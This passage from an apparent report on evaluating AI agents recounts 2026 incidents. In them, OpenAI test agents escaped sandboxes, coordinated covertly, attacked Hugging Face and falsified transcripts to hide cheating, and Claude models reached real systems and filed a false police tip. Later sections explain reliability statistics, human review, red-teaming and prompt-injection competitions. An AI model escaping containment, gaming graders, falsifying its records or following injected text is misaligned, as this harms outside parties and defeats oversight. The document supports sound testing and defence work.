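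These arrangements failed in two sets of incidents in 2026, both at companies that specialise in AI. The first came to light in July at OpenAI, which was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI wanted to learn what the models could do and which safeguards they would need, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. The sandboxes failed to keep the agents off the internet or apart from one another. Agents exploited security flaws in an internal service that the sandboxes shared, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Later they gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents built on an internal research model did most of this, but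 agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and estimated that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

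Faulty tests helped cause all this. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks, which the builders of ExploitGym had not intended. OpenAI counted 198 tasks that none of its models had solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The only thing an agent can do within the rules on an impossible task is give up, and these agents seldom did.

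Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden string by cheating. They had read about the benchmark online and expected the grader to check whether they had found the string in the intended way, so many kept attacking Hugging Face to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check. The agents could have submitted the string days earlier and passed, so here too the grader would have rewarded cheating.

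OpenAI names the search for ready-made solutions as a primary driver of the incident, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers. Under either explanation, testers can take the same precaution of keeping the answers and the grader's code where the agent cannot access them.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

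| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a first message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opens an incident; it fixes the weaknesses it knows of, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
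| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |

The alert that started the investigation came 68 days after the first message and eight days after the break-in. The people who handled the July outage either never received the information from late May or did not understand what it meant. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour during the investigation, with the benefit of hindsight.

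OpenAI has since made its sandboxes more isolated and restricted their internet access. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, the company now requires monitoring of its reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is training models to stop safely when a task is broken.

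The investigation also gives reason to doubt that the trajectory is a true record, which most grading assumes. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents made small falsifications to hide how they had obtained the string. A log made by the payment service or the database is therefore better evidence than one made inside the agent's sandbox. The researchers covered little beyond the week from 7 to 13 July, did not check OpenAI's published account, and worked under an agreement that let OpenAI remove confidential details.

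OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times rarer, so the incident is not a good predictor of how often OpenAI's products attack other companies. But testers often remove safeguards on purpose to see what a model can do, so they need a stronger sandbox than the finished product would.

### Tests that reached real websites

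Most of Anthropic's incidents began with a connection that was open by mistake or by design. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, the model was taking a cybersecurity test built by the same outside partner. The model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and the connection was live.

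Testing for internet access before the first run would have taken a few minutes, and Anthropic's search for these cases shows how hard such a fault is to find afterwards. The company first had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as severe.

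In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on while testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5, as was its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since ended its practice of leaving internet access on.

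On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

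One of these cases needed no technical skill. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's tip form and claimed that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

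Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. That explanation fits the case of the data behind a fee better than the case of the police form. An agent told to invent a task for a page and then do it will naturally fill in a form if the page has one. The test's designers could have foreseen this and prevented it with software that blocked the agent from sending anything to the sites.

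Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Anthropic had already introduced a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the program blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent tests also found several sandbox configuration errors that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

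A company testing an ordinary business agent could very easily repeat the Philadelphia case, though it is unlikely to face 700 agents attacking together. Most business agents can fill in forms and send messages, so the usual remedy is to give the agent saved copies of websites, or a connection that lets it read pages but not submit anything. Both make the test less realistic. A saved page does not log the agent out halfway through a task or change its layout overnight, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises that its environment is artificial.

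## How many tests, what threshold, how much human review

An agent that succeeds in 95 of 100 test runs may not be 95% reliable. The score depends partly on chance, and on whether the runs covered 100 different cases or ten cases ten times each. If people check some of the agent's work, the results after deployment also depend on how many mistakes they catch. Statistical methods can estimate how much chance affected the score, but good data on how many mistakes reviewers catch is much harder to find.

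### What repeated runs reveal

Two agents can have the same average score on a set of tasks but differ in consistency. If both average 75%, one might always solve the same three quarters of the tasks and never the rest, while the other solves every task three times in four. Running each task once cannot distinguish them. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k, which can. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. For k = 4, the first agent scores 75% and the second scores 0.75^4, or about 32%.

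The older, similarly named measure pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. On pass@4 the erratic agent scores 99.6% and the steady one still scores 75%, so the ranking flips. Pass@k suits programming tasks where software can check every attempt and keep a good one, but not customer service, where a customer who gets the wrong refund gains nothing from the attempts that would have gone right.

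To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, or 21%. The shortcut of raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, and it overestimates pass^k on average.

An agent can solve many tasks once but far fewer repeatedly. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. Newer models show the same pattern on harder work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was under 18%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success (58%) but second on pass^20 (47%). These pass^20 figures use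 the generous shortcut, which can put them above the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 44 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs but has a reported pass^20 of 11.75%.

An agent's pass^k does not show how reliable it is for customers who ask only once, as most do. Both of the 75% agents would fail a quarter of them. But the steady agent fails the same tasks each time, so the deployer can find those tasks and give them to staff. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, which is a useful first step. For the tasks it sometimes solves, comparing a successful trajectory with a failed one often shows where the agent went wrong.

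### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the word "reliability" more broadly than a success rate. They took four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and devised twelve measures for them:

| Property | What the researchers measured | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of one task have the same outcome, the same types of action, the same order of actions and similar costs | Five runs of each task |
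| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Deliberate faults and changes, and five rewordings of each task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on successes than on failures, and a score combining both | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | A model judge reads the trajectory |

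Their outcome consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. The steady agent above scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.25. An agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a benchmark with 165 tasks for a general assistant, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but the combined reliability score improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. Most agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but several did much worse on GAIA when the instructions were reworded,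 even though the task stayed the same.

The results on confidence matter most for human review. Recent models have become better at calibration, which means that answers they give with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. They have not clearly become better at discrimination, which means reporting higher confidence on tasks they get right than on tasks they get wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% of them right is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which results a person should check.

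Some of these findings rest on only 26 tasks and five runs. With five runs, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average about 0.2 on outcome consistency, even though its true score is 0. The researchers used a single harness for each benchmark and had GPT-4o, an old model, judge safety. They left safety out of the combined score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. On τ-bench, the most common safety violation was a wrong charge or refund.

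Agents will not necessarily become reliable as they become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right would be reliable, but they argue that two agents with equal, imperfect accuracy can still differ in whether anyone can foresee their failures. They are correct, and a deployer can check this with little effort by rewording its own test cases and running them several times.

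### How many clean tests support a claim

If an agent's reliability is r, the probability that it succeeds on n independent cases in a row is r^n. An unreliable agent can have a perfect record by luck, so the tester chooses n large enough to make that unlikely. For 95% confidence, an agent with reliability r should have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

r^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r)

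For r = 99.9%, n is 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean tests is three divided by the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out. Failures make the requirement grow:

| Reliability to be shown, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The tester must set the number of cases before testing starts. A team that plans 299 cases, sees a failure and keeps adding cases until the results look good no longer has 95% confidence.

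When there are several failures, the same reasoning gives a lower confidence bound, the lowest reliability still compatible with the results. An agent that succeeds on 190 of 200 cases has an observed rate of 95% and a lower bound of about 92%. A business that needs 95% can't tell from these results whether the agent meets the requirement. Such bounds are usually calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact probabilities and so also works for small samples.

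The formula needs different cases, drawn at random from the real workload. Suppose a team runs 100 cases 30 times each and all 3,000 runs succeed. This does not establish a 99.9% success rate, because the 100 cases may leave out a kind of request the agent always gets wrong. If 1% of real requests are of that kind, such as orders paid in two currencies, the chance that 100 random cases include none of them is 0.99^100, or 37%, and repeating the same cases cannot reveal the problem. With 3,000 different cases, the chance of missing them all is practically zero. Repeated runs still help to find failures that occur only sometimes on a given case.

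*READY or Not* therefore groups all the runs of a case when it calculates confidence, along with cases that resemble each other because they come from the same patient, customer or site. Ten requests from one customer with an unusual account are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Even if tests support the claim that an agent is at least 99.9% reliable, a retailer with 50,000 refund requests a year could still expect up to 50 failures.

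### Failures too rare to test for

Showing that disasters are rare enough can take more tests than is practical. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) is the classic statement of this problem for self-driving cars. Road traffic in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. For deaths and injuries together, Kalra and Paddock estimated that the distance would be hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe.

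The same problem arises with an agent that deletes a live database once in 100,000 tasks, because ruling out that failure rate takes about 300,000 runs without a deletion. A team can test agents more easily than cars by running thousands of copies at once in a sandbox, but it still needs 300,000 realistic, distinct cases and a grader that almost never misses a deletion.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a safety researcher objects to part of this reasoning. Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Engineers take many precautions and have some confidence in a vehicle before it drives, so the better question is how much the test miles add to that confidence. The researcher still finds the mileage calculation useful, because companies still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

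The objection is even stronger for business agents, because a deployer can often make the disaster impossible by other means. A few direct requests to the payment system can confirm that it enforces the retailer's 200-dollar limit, without 300,000 conversations with the agent. Statistical testing then has to cover only the failures that such limits don't prevent.

### Setting the target

The arithmetic shows how many cases a target requires, but not what the target should be. One sensible starting point is staff's current accuracy on the same cases, if it is measured in the same way. An agent that works alone needs a higher target than one whose output a person checks before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

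Checking a result saves time on average if the error rate times the time lost to an escaped error exceeds the time the check takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, gives an example in which a full check of a financial draft takes 27 minutes and an escaped error takes ten hours to deal with. Checking every draft then saves time if more than 4.5% (27/600) of drafts contain an error, assuming the check finds every error. If reviewers find only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 9%.

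Averages like these suit ordinary mistakes, but severe failures need their own limits, like the retailer's rule that one leaked address blocks release. READY has an optional constraint that caps the average loss in the worst cases. But in a test with 375 cases, the worst 1% is about four cases, too few to estimate that average precisely.

### How READY chooses the amount of review

*READY or Not*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services, treats the agent and its reviewers as one system. The question is then how much review the system needs to reach a given target. The method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, has three phases:

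1. **Evaluate the work.** The team runs the agent on representative cases and applies the success criterion to each run. It also records something that will be visible in real use, such as the agent's stated confidence.
2. **Choose a review policy.** Using one part of the cases, the team looks for the cheapest policy that reaches the target. A simple policy accepts results above a certain confidence and sends the rest to a person.
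3. **Qualify the policy.** The team freezes the policy and applies it to cases that played no part in choosing it. The policy qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on reliability is at or above the target.

For the simple policy, the reliability of the whole system is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

where c is the share of cases that the system accepts without review, a is the success rate among those cases, and a_h is the success rate among the cases that people review. The share under review is 1 − c. If each review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one with the largest c that still reaches the target.

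Raising the confidence threshold reduces c, because fewer results pass. If the agent tends to be more confident in good results than in bad ones, it also raises a, because the results that drop out are mostly bad. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to quality, a stays the same and any improvement in R has to come from the reviewers.

The third phase uses separate cases because a team that tries many thresholds and keeps the best will tend to pick one that happens to suit the cases it was tried on. To allow for this, the researchers aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing a policy. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

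### The clinical-audit study

The researchers tried the method on cases from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which many of them had helped build. *CliniCARE-Bench* applies 25 kinds of question about hospital records to 30 patients each, for a total of 750 cases. One question asks whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record and answers yes or no, or reports that data are missing or that the case is medically ambiguous.

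Sixteen agents, each a model with its harness, worked through all the cases. The researchers used 375 cases to choose the review policies and the other 375 to test them, with a target of 76%. They assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. Four of the results show how the method behaves:

| Model in the agent | Accuracy alone | Share sent to review | Estimated R | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer accuracy that would do |
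|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are only 0.3 points apart when they work alone, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human review because its confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are right. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, Sonnet 5 is more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Sonnet 5's policy accepts 70.4% of cases, of which 83.7% are right, and sends the other 29.6% to reviewers, who are counted as right 90% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856.

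GLM-5.2 is among the most accurate agents working alone and needs the least review. Its estimate of 76.2% is above the target, but it fails to qualify because the lower bound, 72.5%, is below the target. Reviewers see only 10.9% of cases under this policy, so even if they were always right, the lower bound would rise only to about 73.6%, which is still too low. To qualify, GLM-5.2 would need a stricter threshold that sent 32% of cases to review.

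Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels across all its runs, so there were few thresholds to choose from. Only the threshold that sent every case to a person reached the target plus the margin. The model therefore technically qualifies, but using it this way would not reduce a hospital's review work.

The coarse thresholds also make comparisons at a single target unreliable. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate when the policies were chosen, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Yet Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because the nearest threshold Qwen could use overshot the target by 11 points. The contrast between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is firmer, since Sonnet 5 was more reliable with less review.

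The study shows that the calculation works, but a hospital should not read 76% as a forecast. *READY or Not* describes the mix of verdicts as natural, but Chatrath and colleagues say they balanced it on purpose and warn against using it to estimate how common each outcome is. Both halves of the data also contain the same 25 kinds of question, so the test cannot show how an agent would do on other kinds.

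The answer key is another weakness. Three AI models set the reference verdicts, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases on which all three differed. In another 183 cases, two models outvoted the third. The models disagreed on 26% of the cases, which is about the same as the best agents' error rate, and some of the agents' errors may be faults in the key. Two of the three models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also power agents in the study. However, the models that set the key had the full decision rules for each question, and clinicians reviewed a sample of the verdicts.

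The results also depend on what counts as a success. In the main results, a correct verdict counts however the agent reached it. About 22% of runs contained a serious fault in the investigation, such as a forbidden shortcut. Counting those runs as failures raised average review across all agents and targets from 53% to 70% and narrowed the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 from 9.6 points to 5.3.

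### Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

The routing experiment used no actual reviewers and assumed that they would be 90% accurate. Because the accepted cases were less than 90% accurate at every threshold, overall accuracy could not exceed 90%. A deployer that needed 95% would have to find better reviewers or a better agent.

The amount of review needed depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. Average review across the agents and targets rises from 53% to 76% if reviewers are right 80% of the time, and falls to 39% if they are always right. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, no policy that leaves the agent any work of its own can meet a target above 77.5%.

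The published tables show roughly how demanding 90% is. Sonnet 5's policy sent 111 of the 375 test cases to review, and the agent had already answered about 61 of these correctly. Even if reviewers never changed a right answer to a wrong one, they would have to correct about 39 of the 50 wrong answers, or 78%, to be right on 90% of the 111 cases.

Radiologists in one experiment did far worse than that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

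If reviewers of the clinical audits corrected errors at the experienced radiologists' rate, they would be right on about 75% of the cases from Sonnet 5 and 76% of those from GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 would still qualify, because it needs only 67.7%, but GPT-5.4 would not, because it needs 80.5%. At the inexperienced readers' rate, both would fail. This is only an illustration, because chart audits differ from mammograms and a reviewer may have more time. But which models qualify depends on how often reviewers correct errors, and nobody measured that in these audits.

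Other evidence supports this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that AI-written code reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved them no time. READY cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

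The number of requests is another problem for people who approve an agent's actions one at a time. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of requests for actions that went beyond the task, depending on how the permission system worked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Incident reports leave out the mistakes that reviewers stopped, so they can't show how often review works.

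*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at it, because reviewers get used to approving, lose track of what the agent is doing and let their skills fade. The argument draws on automation research going back to 1983, and the evidence on agents is still early. If the argument is right, a reviewer's accuracy in the first week will overstate their accuracy in the sixth month.

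AI reviewers have the same problem, because their results also depend on how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on financial drafts with planted errors and limited how many figures it could look up. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The test used only 25 faulty drafts at each level and is not direct evidence about people, but it suggests asking how much of the evidence any reviewer, human or AI, has time to check.

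A deployer can measure its own reviewers by mixing known errors into their normal queue. According to the table of clean tests, catching 29 of 29 planted errors, or 45 of 46, would support a catch rate of at least 90%. READY says the formula should use the lower bound of such an estimate. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, and the deployer should repeat the test after some months in case reviewers have become less attentive.

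Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, so in important cases the reviewer could decide first and then look at the agent's decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that approving every action is already becoming hard to sustain. Its alternatives include reviewing the agent's plan before it starts and flagging irreversible actions. For the refund agent, reviewing five well-prepared cases an hour would probably protect customers better than answering 200 pop-up requests.

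### When a change calls for new tests

A qualified policy applies to one combination of agent, tools, cases and reviewers. *READY or Not* sets out what to do when part of it changes:

| What has changed | What the deployer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The target, the reviewers' accuracy or the cost of review | Recalculates the review policy from the existing results | Planted errors show that reviewers are right 80% of the time, not 90% |
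| The success criterion or the grader | Regrades the saved trajectories, or reruns any case whose record lacks something the new grader needs | A new rule forbids opening unrelated customer records |
| The model, harness, tools, environment or mix of cases | Reruns the agent and qualifies it again | The vendor replaces the model, or the company starts selling in another country |

The first two rows show a strong practical reason to keep complete trajectories. Recalculating takes minutes and regrading may take hours, while a full rerun can take weeks of work. The rules cover only changes that the deployer knows about. A vendor can void a qualification by updating a model without telling its customers, so the contract should require notice of updates.

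READY also forbids a team from adjusting a failed policy until it passes on the same test cases. The team may choose a new threshold from the development cases, but if it tries one target after another and reports the one that passed, the 95% no longer holds. Buyers have the same problem when they compare many agents. If 16 agents were all just below the target and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. A buyer should retest the winner on new cases before relying on its score.

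For small changes, such as a reworded instruction, a team can first check whether the agent got worse by running the old and new versions on the same cases. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses McNemar's test for this, which counts only the cases where the two versions' results differ. Suppose the old version passes 190 of 200 cases and the new one passes 181. A test that treats the runs as separate samples gives p ≈ 0.08, so the difference could easily be chance. But if 12 cases went from pass to fail and only three from fail to pass, the paired test gives p ≈ 0.04, which is good reason to hold the change back and read those 12 trajectories. Once the team has used those trajectories to repair the agent, it needs new cases to measure the repaired version's reliability.

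## Testing agents against deliberate attack

A reliability figure describes how an agent does on cases drawn at random from its ordinary work, but attackers choose theirs deliberately. Someone who wants the retailer's refund agent to pay out money it shouldn't will try one message after another, building on whichever comes closest, and needs only one to work. An agent that handles 99.9% of honest requests correctly may still fail every time on a message no honest customer would write. Testers therefore have to search for failures as an attacker would, and record how long the search takes and how much harm each failure could do.

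### Why a low success rate is not enough

An attacker can often make 100 attempts at almost no cost. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The gap at 100 probably arises because some targets fail quickly and others withstand almost every attack, so many later attempts go to targets that are unlikely to fail.

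Attempts also depend on each other, because attackers reuse what works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which one participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single percentage doesn't show any of this, so testers should report how many attempts they made on each scenario and how many scenarios they broke at least once.

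### Prompt injection

Most attacks on agents use prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can inject text directly, by writing to the agent, or indirectly, by putting it in an email, web page or file that the agent will read while working for someone else. The US standards agency NIST calls the indirect form "agent hijacking".

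An agent that follows such text can use whatever permissions its owner has granted. The risk of data theft is greatest when an agent can read private data, receive material from outsiders and send messages, because an attacker can then use planted text to direct what the agent collects and where it sends it. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an indirect attack to extract data without any action by the user.

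### Organising a red-team exercise

A red team is a group of testers who play the attacker with the deployer's permission. The deployer should settle the terms before they start. For the refund agent, a plan might look like this:

| Decision | Plan for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | The version due for release, in the sandbox, with the dummy payment service. Testers may use the chat, customers' photos and the free-text fields in orders and returns |
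| Goals | A refund that the policy forbids, another customer's details, or a payment to a different account |
| Testers | Two outside specialists and a member of the fraud team |
| Knowledge | The refund policy and the list of tools |
| Attempts | 200 for each goal, with every failure logged |
| Breach | The payment or order log shows a forbidden action, or the chat shows forbidden data. An attempt that the software blocks is recorded separately as a serious failure |
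| Severity | The critical, serious and minor levels from the main test plan |
| Repair | A named engineer finds and fixes the cause |
| Retest | Testers replay each successful attack many times, then try to get around the repair |

The exercise includes a fraud specialist because outside testers know how models fail but may not know how customers cheat. Giving testers inside knowledge makes the test harder on the agent than most real attacks, which partly makes up for the exercise being short.

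The retest needs to be repeated because an attack may work only some of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed, although the success rate for the most robust models was at least 50%. If an attack works half the time, one failed replay is only weak evidence of a repair, but five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

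Testers should also mix in honest requests, since an agent can resist attacks by doing very little. The security vendor Reco found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time. Empty replies to attackers do no harm, but the retailer needs to know whether honest customers get them too.

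### Two public competitions

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan held what was then the largest public competition in attacking AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, whose names they could not see. The 44 simulated scenarios included a medical assistant that had to avoid revealing one patient's records to another. AI judges gave quick verdicts, and experts from the UK and US government institutes could decide appeals.

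About 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 breaches, and participants broke every model on every type of forbidden behaviour they targeted. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The organisers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. Most of the models failed on nearly every behaviour within ten tries per behaviour.

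Those models are now out of date. Gray Swan also hosted a later competition, described by Dziemian and colleagues, that covered only indirect attacks. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action and a model judged the reply. This definition of a breach is sensible because users often read only the final reply.

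Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore make it look more secure than it is.

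Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. But the rates are averages across people of very different skill, and an expert may succeed much more often. Participants also could not adapt to the agent's replies over several turns. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo in which attempts to get past the model's safety rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in multi-turn scenarios.

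### Results for newer models

Developers have since made their models much harder to hijack. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures from April 2026, reports that a single attempt on the benchmark built from the 2025 competition succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 on another Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Cross gives October figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

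The same model can resist attacks much better in one agent than in another, so a company whose agent operates a graphical interface learns little from tests in a coding environment. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but when the model used a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

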